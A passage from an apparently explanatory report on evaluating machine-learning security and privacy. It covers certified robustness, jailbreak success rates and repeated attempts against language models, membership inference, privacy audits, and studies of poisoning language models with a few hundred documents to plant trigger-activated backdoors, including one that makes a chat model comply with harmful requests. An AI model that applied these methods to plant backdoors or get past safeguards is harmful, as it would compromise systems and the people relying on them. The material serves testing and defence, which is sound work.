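1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Classify all the copies and return the most common label.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower confidence bound pA for the probability of the winning label and an upper bound pB for the runner-up.
4. Compute the certified radius R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

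Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 90%. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. No change with an ℓ2 size below 0.64 can alter the winner of the vote, because two images close together produce noisy copies that largely overlap, so their vote shares can't differ much. Some versions derive the radius from differential privacy.

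The guarantee holds only at the chosen level of confidence, and the number of copies limits R. If all 1,000 copies receive the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives R = 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies that all receive the same label, R rises only to 1.9. Every prediction then takes 100,000 runs of the model, which would be hard to fit into the hospital's two-second limit.

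A radius of 0.64 also gives less protection than it seems to. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. An attacker who changes every value by the same amount reaches an ℓ2 size of 0.64 when each change is 0.42 brightness levels out of 255. The hospital wants protection against changes of 4 levels. At pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, that would require σ of about 4.75, nearly five times the full brightness range, and this much noise would hide any mole.

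### Do certificates amount to security?

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that robustness certificates do not yet make a model secure. Besides the gaps already mentioned, such as rotations and wrong labels, they object that a user cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has tampered with an input, because the calculation starts from whatever image arrives. An image that already fools the model can also have a certificate, which then guarantees that small changes will not correct the mistake. This problem is hidden in research papers because the researchers know the true labels, but a hospital receiving a new image does not know its true label.

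They also warn that publishing certificates may help attackers, who learn how much they must change an input before an adversarial example can exist. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They worry more about how buyers understand the word "guaranteed". An organisation that trusts it may drop other safeguards, which would make certification "security theater".

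The objection about tampering can be partly answered if the attacker cannot exceed r. If the image that arrives has a certified radius larger than r in the same norm, the original image must lie inside that radius, and the model would have given it the same label. Any mistake in the label would therefore have occurred without the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant against an attacker with a known limit, but they doubt that real attackers keep to one. The clinic with its rotated photographs is an example of an attacker that does not keep to such a limit.

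Another reply is that partial protection is better than none. The paper agrees that this is true mathematically, but says it may not be true for an organisation, depending on what the organisation does with the certificate. The paper offers no measurements of this. Certified accuracy on labelled test images is still a useful measurement because no future attack within the stated limit can lower it, whereas future attacks can lower AutoAttack scores. A supplier should report certified accuracy with the norm, the radius, the confidence level and the clean accuracy, and should not offer it as a replacement for testing with attacks outside that norm.

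### Natural distribution shift

Inputs can differ from the training data without any attacker, for example when a clinic buys a new camera or its patients have darker skin than most people in the training set. Testers measure the effect by collecting and labelling pictures from each new setting and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the original test set. They don't need to search for the worst picture, because no attacker is choosing one, but they should report results separately for each camera and patient group. An average over ten clinics can hide one where the model misses half the melanomas. A good PGD score does not replace this test, since a new camera may change colours and focus by far more than r.

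### Attack success rates for language models

Language models have no natural r. An attacker can write any prompt, so testers limit the effort instead, for example the number of attempts or the hours of work. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of forbidden goals that the attacker achieves. If a tester tries to obtain 200 forbidden answers and gets 12, the rate is 6%. (In prompt injection, the goal is often an action and not an answer.)

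A person or program has to judge whether each attack succeeded. A program that searches for refusal phrases counts any answer without one as a success, even if the answer is nonsense. A second language model can read the whole answer but also makes mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and that a judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. It would report 45 + 38 = 83 successes, or 8.3% instead of 5%. A judge that catches 60% and flags nothing wrongly would report 3%. Two equally safe models could therefore get very different scores if different judges graded them. Testers should use the same judge for every model they compare, and have people grade a random sample of answers to estimate the judge's error rates.

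The number of attempts matters even more. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail nine times and work on the tenth. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in an image classifier with random components, which mislabelled clean images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit a picture until the model got it wrong. If each attempt on a language model has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

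Estimating the success rate over repeated attempts from the average for a single attempt can also mislead. An average of 1% may mean that attacks reach every forbidden goal one time in a hundred, or that they always reach one goal in a hundred and never reach the rest. In the second case, 100 attempts per goal still give a success rate of 1%. The tester has to make the repeated attempts and report the rate after 1, 10 and 100 of them. Which rate matters depends on the threat model. A service that blocks accounts after a few suspicious prompts limits repeated attempts, while an attacker who can download the model can keep trying.

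Many published tests use a fixed set of prompts. These are convenient for comparing versions of a model, but they overstate robustness because the prompts predate the defence, as did the old attacks used to test image classifiers. Developers may also have trained the model to refuse those prompts, or close variants, without making it resist new ones. A low success rate on a fixed set shows that known attacks now rarely work. To learn more, developers must give testers access to the finished system, including its filters, and enough time to adapt their attacks, and must repeat the tests after every significant change.

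Recent work gives little reason to expect that defences for language models will hold up better than those for image classifiers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed multimodal systems, which process images as well as text. Most of the re-tests it cites are of image classifiers, so they do not establish how often defences for text fail. Certificates offer limited help for language models. Some cover a limited number of edits to a sequence, as Cullen and colleagues point out, but a jailbreak can replace the whole prompt.

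## Measuring what a model reveals about its training data

There are two ways to measure how much a trained model reveals about its training records. A tester can attack the model, which gives a lower bound on the leakage because a better attack might reveal more. Or the developers can train the model with differential privacy (DP) and calculate ε, which gives an upper bound that holds against every attack, including future ones.

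The true leakage lies between the two bounds, and the gap is often wide. One reason is that the DP calculation assumes an extremely well-informed attacker. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, describe this attacker as someone who sees every gradient computed during training and knows all but one training record, though few real attackers have either advantage.

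### The likelihood-ratio attack

Testers usually measure what a model reveals about its training data with membership inference attacks. Those with enough computing power generally use the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, built it on the observation that some records are easy for any model. High confidence on a record is therefore weak evidence that the model trained on it, unless the attacker knows how confident a model would be without that training.

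1. Train many "shadow" models that imitate the target model, using random samples of similar data. Half of them train on the record and half do not.
2. Take each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label and transform it to φ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the record, and another to the values from models that did not.
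4. Query the target model with the record and transform its confidence in the same way.
5. Divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, flag the record as a member.

The transformation spreads out confidences that are clustered near 1. It turns 0.9 into 2.2, 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9, and the results are close to normally distributed. Because a normal distribution has only two parameters, the attacker needs far fewer shadow models than if they had to estimate the distribution's shape from the data alone.

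Suppose an applicant's mole looks unusual. Shadow models trained on the picture score about 5 on it, the others score about 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the hospital's model scores 4.5, a confidence of 98.9%, the ratio is e³, or about 20. Suppose instead that the mole is ordinary, and shadow models score 6.5 with the picture and 6 without it, with the same standard deviation. If the hospital's model scores 6.5, its confidence is higher, at 99.85%, but the ratio is only 1.13, which is almost no evidence of membership.

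The same shadow models can be used to test every record, as long as each record is in half of their training sets. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their datasets. They also wrote an offline version of the attack that uses only models trained without the record, so the attacker can train them before choosing which record to test. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version's true positive rate was up to 20% lower than the original's. The attack worked just as well when the shadow models shared no training data with the target, as would be the case for the employer in the hospital's privacy requirement.

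### Why average accuracy misleads

Before LiRA, most researchers measured an attack by its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues tested the simplest attack, a fixed threshold on the loss, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy. It was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as most likely to be members. On the 1% with the highest loss, which it labelled non-members, it was always right. If a model were trained on patient records, an employer could use this attack to establish that someone had not been a patient, but hardly ever that someone had.

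They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. The table shows how this changes the comparison between attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Average accuracy | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models and a trained membership classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% |
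| Attack that makes confident guesses only about outliers | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The outlier attack ranks last of the four attacks by accuracy because it makes no confident guesses about most images, but it ranks second by the number of people it exposes. On CIFAR-100, LiRA's true positive rate reached 27.6%.

Another common summary, the area under the curve (AUC), has the same fault. It is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the area comes from false positive rates above 50%, at which no attacker could trust a flag. A tester may also report the AUC, but should not use it to accept or reject a model.

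### What a flag proves

Even with a good true positive rate, how far an attacker can trust a particular flag also depends on the base rate, the share of members among the candidates. For example, an attack with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, run on 100,000 people, would flag about 5% of the members and 0.1% of the non-members, so the fraction of flags that are correct depends on how many of the 100,000 are members.

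A membership inference attack might flag 5% of members, the people whose data was used in training, and 0.1% of non-members. Among 100,000 people, half of them members, it flags 2,500 members and 50 non-members, so a flagged person is a member 98% of the time. If only 1% are members, it flags 50 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so a flagged person is a member about 34% of the time, even though the attack and the model are the same.

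A flag multiplies the odds of membership by the ratio of the two rates, here 50. Odds of 1 to 99 become 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. That can still harm the applicant, since an employer might turn someone down on much weaker evidence. The right starting odds depend on what the attacker already knows. An employer who runs the attack on every resident of a large city starts from a very low base rate, while one who knows that the applicant attended the hospital's skin clinic may start near 50%. Testers should calculate the result for several base rates.

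DP caps this multiplier at e^ε when δ is negligible. With ε = 1, a flag can therefore raise a 1% probability to at most 2.7%.

### Does LiRA overstate the risk?

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) argues that earlier tests made LiRA look too strong. The models in those tests had overfitted, at least in their confidence. The testers also set the attack's threshold using known members of the target model's training set, which an outside attacker cannot do, and assumed that half the candidates were members.

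In the new study, the researchers trained models in three ways. They trained one set as in the original LiRA experiments. For another, they used stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied alterations of the training images and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. For the third, they combined such measures with transfer learning, in which developers adapt a model already trained on a large general dataset to their own task. The researchers used each of the 256 models in turn as the target and set each threshold using only shadow models. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for an intended false positive rate of 0.1%. The loss ratio is the average loss on test data divided by the average loss on training data.

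| Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | True positive rate | Share of flags that are correct if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original experiments | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.2% | 51% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.8% | 22% |
| The same with transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.6% | 5% |

The best-protected models were also the most accurate. On CIFAR-100, the stronger measures alone lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but adding transfer learning raised it from 69% to 84%. A model that recognises traffic signs leaked little even with ordinary training.

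Attackers also had trouble choosing a threshold. When they aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% against the CIFAR-10 models with stronger measures, the rate they got averaged 0.033% and varied greatly across targets.

The flagged sets were hard to reproduce. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole CIFAR-10 procedure 12 times, changing only the random seed. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, about half of the images flagged by either of two runs were flagged by both. All 12 runs flagged only 367 of the 4,833 images that at least one had flagged, or 7.6%. This is partly because each model has only about 25,000 non-members. A rate of 0.001% therefore allows 0.25 false positives, so the threshold depends on the highest-scoring non-member.

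LiRA's rankings were more consistent between runs. On average, two runs shared 330 of their 500 highest-ranked images, and most images that dropped out of the top 500 still ranked close to it. A hospital could use LiRA to find a broad group of exposed patients, but should not treat the flags from one run as a complete list. Jebreel and Sánchez also point out that disagreement between runs does not make a particular released model safe. The employer attacks only the model that the hospital released, so an applicant exposed by that model is still exposed even if another training run would have exposed someone else.

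In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue, conversely, that the usual tests understate the risk to the people most exposed. A true positive rate over random records is still an average, so it mostly reflects ordinary records. They instead measured the attack's success on canaries, which are records designed to resemble the most vulnerable ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate on canaries was between 2 and more than 50 times as high as on random CIFAR-10 images.

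Canaries also changed the ranking of the defences. One defence, which trains the final model on artificial images instead of private ones, appeared to be among the most private over the whole dataset but had the second-worst leakage for the most vulnerable records.

Canaries, like adaptive attacks, have to be designed to suit the defence. Mislabelled images are a good default because a model can predict the assigned label only by memorizing the example. They work poorly against defences that first learn from images without labels, because changing a label then makes little difference. For these defences, Aerni and colleagues used images unlike the rest of the dataset, and for another defence they used near-duplicates.

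The two papers are compatible because they measure different things. Jebreel and Sánchez are right that a tester should attack the model as its owner would train it in practice, using a threshold that a real attacker could set. But their figures are averages over all images, so they don't show whether the same training protects the most exposed ones. This matters because, as Aerni and colleagues rightly argue, privacy failures affect individuals, and a patient with a rare skin condition may be at far greater risk than the average.

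The hospital should therefore train its candidate model as it would for release, add canaries and report both results. It set a limit of a 0.3% true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate. Even the best CIFAR-10 models in the re-evaluation would have exceeded this limit, with a true positive rate of 0.6% on ordinary images. The hospital also has to run the attack on the final model, because adversarial training or planted data can increase the exposure of ordinary records.

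### Cheaper predictors of leakage

Training 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 took Jebreel and Sánchez about 29 hours, compared with seven minutes for one model. Organisations that have to screen many models want a faster method. The gap between training and test accuracy is quicker to measure but can be misleading. The original CIFAR-10 models were only six percentage points more accurate on training images than on test images, yet their test loss was 71 times their training loss because their predictions were far more confident on the training images.

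The loss ratio reflects this difference in confidence. Across 41 configurations, models with higher ratios consistently leaked more to LiRA, and those with ratios below 2 were much less vulnerable. A low ratio can also mean that the model learned too little, so it should be read together with test accuracy.

Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, looked for signs of leakage in the weights alone. Their work concerns secure research facilities, which must check before releasing a model that it does not disclose its training data. One of their measures, the stable rank, is the sum of the squared weights in a layer divided by the square of the layer's largest singular value, which is the most the layer can stretch an input. It is low when a few strong patterns dominate the layer and high when the weights look random. Models with a higher stable rank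 had a higher LiRA AUC. At low false positive rates, another measure of the weights, the log α-norm, was the better predictor, and higher values went with less leakage. Both measures predicted leakage better than the accuracy gap did. The experiments covered only simple fully connected networks, trained without dropout on one image dataset and one table of numbers, so it is too early to rely on these measures for other designs.

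Some predictors work on single records. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that counts how often the model labels a record correctly during training. It takes a single training run, and its correlation with a measure that requires many runs was 0.85. A tester can use it to choose which patients' pictures to attack first.

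All these measures are useful for discarding bad candidate models early. None of them gives an upper or lower bound on leakage, so a model that passes the screening still needs to be tested with a proper attack.

### Auditing a privacy guarantee

A privacy audit converts an attack's success into a lower bound on ε. The formula comes from rearranging DP's limit on an attack's true positive rate (TPR) at a given false positive rate (FPR):

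ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

With rates of 5% and 0.1% and a negligible δ, the bound is ln 50, or about 3.9. If the developers had claimed ε = 2, either their proof or their code would be wrong. If they had claimed ε = 8, the audit result would be consistent with the claim but would not prove it.

The measured rates are estimates, so the auditor replaces the TPR with the lower end of its confidence interval and the FPR with the upper end. This makes a large difference when false positives are rare. The table assumes a measured TPR of exactly 5%, a measured FPR of exactly 0.1%, independent trials and 95% intervals.

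| Trials with the record and without it | False positives | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 each | 1 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 each | 10 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 each | 100 | 3.7 |

The number of trials also limits how much privacy loss an audit can show. With 5,000 trials of each kind, an attack that never makes a mistake gives a lower bound on epsilon of about 7.2, even if the algorithm provides no privacy. An auditor who reports a low bound should also report the highest bound that number of trials could have produced.

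In the basic form of audit, each trial is a new training run. The auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to include a chosen record, trains the model, and then guesses from the resulting model whether the record was included. Thousands of runs are practical for a small model but not for a large one. Auditors can instead test many records in a single model, but the formula is then not strictly valid because all the results depend on the same training run.

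*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that avoids repeated training. The auditor prepares many canaries, tosses a separate coin for each to decide whether to include it, and trains the model once. The excluded canaries serve as the control group. The auditor then guesses which canaries were included and may skip doubtful cases. Under DP with a negligible δ, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6. This bound is usually looser than one obtained from many training runs.

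An audit tests only the mathematical claim. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, 2025) arranges what an evaluator should check in a pyramid. The top level contains ε and the unit of privacy, such as one photograph or one patient. The lower levels include the correctness of the algorithm, access control and how the organisation collects its data. Each level depends on those beneath it, so a small ε does not protect patients if the original photographs are on an unprotected server.

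### An error in the accounting

The privacy proof itself can be wrong. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the standard privacy analysis of DP-SGD covers the noisy sum of the clipped gradients but ignores the algorithm's division of that sum by the expected batch size.

The omission matters because the expected batch size is the number of records times the sampling probability. Adding a record changes the divisor and therefore the size of the noise in every coordinate of the update. Suppose an attacker knows the noise setting and the sampling probability, and must decide whether the dataset has four records or five. The noise in the final update is 20% smaller with five records than with four. The attacker could hardly detect this from a single coordinate, but an update to 26,010 weights contains 26,010 samples of the noise, enough to estimate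 its size to within about half a percent. A larger model gives the attacker more samples, so the guarantee weakens as the model grows. Some implementations divide by the actual batch size instead, which causes a similar problem.

Wang and colleagues audited single training steps of four published methods on datasets of four and five images, with 10,000 trials per result. All four leaked more than the standard analysis allows. Three of the methods use Opacus, Meta's library for private training. Version 0.13.0 of Opacus divides the summed gradients by the actual batch size, versions 0.14.0 to 1.4 by the expected size, and version 1.5 by the expected size rounded down. An earlier audit of Opacus found an ε of about 2.5 on a small dataset where the library reported 1.2.

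It is less clear how much this matters for datasets of normal size. The audit takes too much computation to run on them, so Wang and colleagues calculated bounds instead. For 60,000 images, methods that divide by the expected batch size still had a noticeably weaker guarantee than claimed, while the guarantee for the method that divides by the actual size was close to the claim. A weaker guarantee allows more leakage but doesn't show that it occurs. The paper proves that its bound is exact only when every record is in every batch, which is not how people normally use DP-SGD.

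A hospital can avoid the problem by dividing by a constant chosen without looking at the dataset. Calculations that use only the noisy sum and public constants cannot reveal more than the sum does. The hospital should also record the library version next to ε, because the same settings may give different guarantees in different versions.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to the summed gradients regardless of batch size, then divides the result by the batch size. The noise per coordinate is therefore σC/10 in a batch of 10 and σC/1,000 in a batch of 1,000. Large datasets permit large batches, so models trained on them can tolerate noise that would ruin a model trained on a few dozen records.

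To measure how much a model reveals when its training set is small, Maciazek and Allison adapted pre-trained image classifiers to new tasks using 10 to 40 training images, then tried to recover those images from the resulting models. Their attacker knows the weights, the training code, the number of images and the kind of data, but none of the images. The attacker trains many shadow models and uses them to train a separate network to turn a classifier's weights into a training image.

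A reconstruction can resemble a training image by luck, so the researchers also counted matches with images from a different training set as false positives. With 10 training images and a 1% false-positive rate, the attack recovered a recognisable image from 43% of the handwritten-digit models, 22% of the CIFAR-10 models and 39% of the face models. With 40 images, these rates fell to about 5%. DP-SGD strong enough to stop the attack lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points.

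Transfer learning protected models trained on about 25,000 images against membership inference, but it did not stop attackers from recovering whole pictures when the training set was tiny. A hospital that adapts a public model to a rare disease with 20 photographs has such a training set, and using DP to protect it may make the model too inaccurate to use.

DP also reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Li and colleagues summarise a theory by Vitaly Feldman that real datasets contain many rare subgroups, some represented by a single record. A model can learn to label a subgroup with only one record only by memorizing that record, which DP is designed to prevent. The model may therefore lose more accuracy on a rare type of melanoma than it does overall. The hospital would not detect this loss by checking that the model identifies 90% of melanomas, unless it also tested rare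 types separately.

### Membership inference on language models

Membership inference has worked less well on language models than on image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models for 20 passes over half a million sentences, and LiRA still reached only a 1.4% true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate. Developers of large models usually train on far more text and repeat it much less, so each passage has less effect on the model.

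The largest test so far is *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues. They ran LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, training the shadow models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Training shadow models takes so much compute that few attackers could do as well against a commercial model many times larger. As with images, a few passages may still be badly exposed even if the attack's average success is low.

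Attacks that need less computation had earlier seemed to do much better, largely because of flawed test sets. Researchers often chose non-members from articles written after the model's training data had been collected, so that the model could not have seen them. Non-members were then more recent than members, and an attack could succeed by recognising recent names and events. Duan, Suri and colleagues removed most such differences in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that the attacks barely beat random guessing in most settings. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr sorted members from non-members without querying any model and did better than the attacks on the published test sets.

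A tester can check whether a simple classifier can separate members from non-members using the text alone. If it can, the test set is useless for measuring leakage. The reliable solution is to choose both groups at random from the same pool before training. Only the developer can do this, so outsiders have difficulty proving that a company trained on their work.

### Extraction and private training

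Testers can check extracted text against the training data, so they need no such comparison group. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, used membership scores to select 1,800 promising samples, and found that 604 contained memorized text, including some personal contact information.

To measure memorization systematically, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the next 50 word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), also led by Carlini, found that models reproduce more text when they are larger, when the passage occurs more often in the training data and when the prompt is longer. The effect of repetition explains how extraction can succeed while membership inference on the same kind of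 model does little better than guessing. Membership tests average over ordinary passages, most of which the model saw once or a few times, whereas extraction needs only a few heavily repeated passages to succeed. The extraction rate is again only a lower bound on memorization, because it depends on the prompts and misses passages that the model reproduces with small changes.

The alternative is a proven upper bound, which currently comes with a loss in performance. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in 2025, with DP from the start. Wang and colleagues quote Google's description of it as "the world's most capable differentially private LLM". Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with a δ of about one in ten billion, so an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can have a true positive rate of at most 0.74%. Google also ran the 50-token extraction test and detected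 no memorization. The model performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for a person whose information appears in several. If someone's address appears in ten sequences, the guarantee for all ten together has an ε of 20, about as weak as the one for the 2020 US census. A company that wants to train privately on its customers' emails would need a guarantee that covers everything from one customer, which requires more noise or more customers to keep the same ε.

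## Measuring the security of data, model and supply chain

Robustness and privacy tests examine one trained model. Security also covers the data behind the model, the files and packages its builders downloaded, and the service that runs it. An attacker might need a few hundred planted documents, a budget for queries or one stolen password, and nobody can combine these into a single score. An average would also mislead, because a hospital whose pipeline passes 99 of 100 checks can still lose its model through the one it fails. Testers therefore report each stage separately, along with the attacks that each test could not have detected.

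### Poisoned data

Cavallaro and De Cristofaro describe a backdoor attack as one optimisation problem inside another. In simplified form:

max over P of S(θ*), where θ* minimises the loss on D ∪ P

Here D is the clean training set, P the planted records, θ* the weights that result from training on both, and S the probability that the trigger works. The inner problem is the victim's entire training run. A tester has to retrain the model to measure the effect of each set of planted records, whereas a tester looking for adversarial examples only needs the finished model. Poisoning tests therefore usually cover few attacks and may miss a stronger one.

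Testers report two figures for a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model still handles correctly. An effective backdoor scores high on both, so a normal accuracy test won't reveal it. If the attacker only wants to make the model worse in general, testers measure the attack's success by the drop in clean accuracy.

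Both figures depend on how much data the attacker controls. Researchers used to state this as a share of the training set, often 0.1% for language models. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents at the average length in the study described next. Few attackers could plant that many, so large models seemed fairly safe.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share of poisoned training data matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, though some of the smaller models received half or twice as much. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the team trained three models for each combination of model size, amount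 of data and number of poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The team measured gibberish by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger means noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on over 20 times as much clean data.

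Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model stays in English when the input contains a phrase similar to the trigger. It stayed high, so a tester who guesses almost the right trigger will usually find nothing. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chat model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the attack succeeded, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

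The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent misuse its tools in particular situations might need more. The largest model tested was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study shows that poisoning a tiny share of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor, and that a larger training set does not dilute the attack in the way people had assumed, but it does not show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial chatbot.

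The hospital assumed that one supplier provides 1% of the training pictures for its mole classifier. It should also state the number of pictures, because 1% is 50 pictures in a set of 5,000 but 5,000 in a set of 500,000. The results for text may not hold for image classifiers, so the hospital has to test its own model with several different numbers of pictures from the supplier.

The test also needs enough pictures. The requirement allows the poisoned model to miss at most 2 percentage points more marked melanomas than a clean one. If each model misses about 10% of 400 marked melanomas, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points when the errors are independent, so chance alone could determine whether the model meets the requirement. Testing both models on the same pictures usually reduces this error. Training runs also differ even on identical data, so the hospital should train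 each version several times.

A major limitation of this test is that the tester must know the trigger. Someone who receives a finished model from a supplier doesn't know it, and there are far too many possible marks and phrases to try them all. Controls on the data, such as limits on how much one supplier may contribute, don't require knowing the trigger. Differential privacy can also bound the effect of a few planted records.

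### Copied and stolen models

Testers measure a model's vulnerability to extraction by trying to build a copy of it. The main metric is agreement, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer. Agreement differs from accuracy because a faithful copy also reproduces the original's mistakes.

As with accuracy, the mix of test pictures can distort agreement. If the hospital's model recognises 90% of melanomas and 90% of harmless moles, and 95% of the test pictures show harmless moles, it answers "harmless" 86% of the time. A worthless copy that always answers "harmless" would agree with it on 86% of the pictures. The tester should report agreement separately for melanomas and harmless moles.

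The extracted copy also needs to be compared with a baseline: a model that a competitor could train on public mole pictures without sending the hospital any queries. If that model agrees with the hospital's on 80% of pictures and the extracted copy agrees on 92%, the queries added 12 percentage points of agreement.

The other figure is the attack's cost, usually measured in queries. At an invented price of one cent per answer, 50,000 answers would cost $500, while paying doctors $2 per picture to label the same pictures would cost $100,000. Services can raise the attack's cost by returning only the label instead of exact probabilities, or by limiting the queries per account. But a limit per account does little against an attacker who opens a hundred accounts, and the measured cost falls whenever someone finds a more efficient attack.

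The dishonest clinic only needs a substitute model on which to prepare retouched pictures, so a copy that agrees only moderately well with the original may be good enough. For this threat, the tester should measure how many adversarial examples made on the copy also fool the original.

Someone who steals the weights gets a perfect copy of the model without any queries. Testers measure this risk by counting the people and programs that can read the weight file, trying to reach it with an ordinary employee's account, and recording how long the security team takes to notice. Tests of the model's answers can't measure it. Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of large models. A model with 13 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 26 gigabytes, so a thief restricted to one gigabyte a day would need 26 days. A mole classifier with 25 million weights at four bytes each is only 100 megabytes,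 which fits within the daily limit, so a thief could copy it in minutes.

Watermarks and fingerprints help an owner prove that a model was stolen. To watermark a model, the owner plants a backdoor by training it to give chosen wrong answers on a set of secret inputs. If a suspect model gives the same answers, the owner has evidence of copying. With two classes and 20 secret inputs, an unrelated model that had an independent 50% chance of matching each answer would match all 20 about once in a million times. But separately trained models often make the same mistakes, so the owner should measure how often such models match the chosen answers instead of assuming 50%.

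Fingerprinting leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't reduce its accuracy. The owner searches for inputs on which the original model gives unusual answers and tries them on the suspected copy. The risk of a false accusation is higher if both models were trained on the same public data.

A mismatch does not rule out theft, because fine-tuning may erase a watermark, and an extracted copy may never acquire it if the thief's queries did not include the secret inputs. A match can also be faked, since anyone with access to a model can search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that produce chosen answers. An owner can counter this objection by depositing a cryptographic hash of the secret inputs and answers with a third party before releasing the model. A hash is a short code, and finding different contents with the same code is practically impossible.

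### Model files, signatures and ingredient lists

Most developers start from someone else's model and packages. The usual checks answer different questions about these downloads.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of a model file | The scanner found no known dangerous commands | New or disguised commands; backdoors in the weights |
| File format that stores only weights | Loading the weights runs no hidden code | Backdoors in the weights; code supplied alongside |
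| Signature | The file has not changed since the key holder signed it | Whether the signer was honest and kept the key safe |
| Provenance record | Which system built the file, and from which source | Whether the source, data and build were free of tampering |
| Bill of materials | Which components the supplier lists | Whether the list is complete and true |
| Lock file with hashes | Every installation uses the same packages | Whether those packages were harmful from the start |

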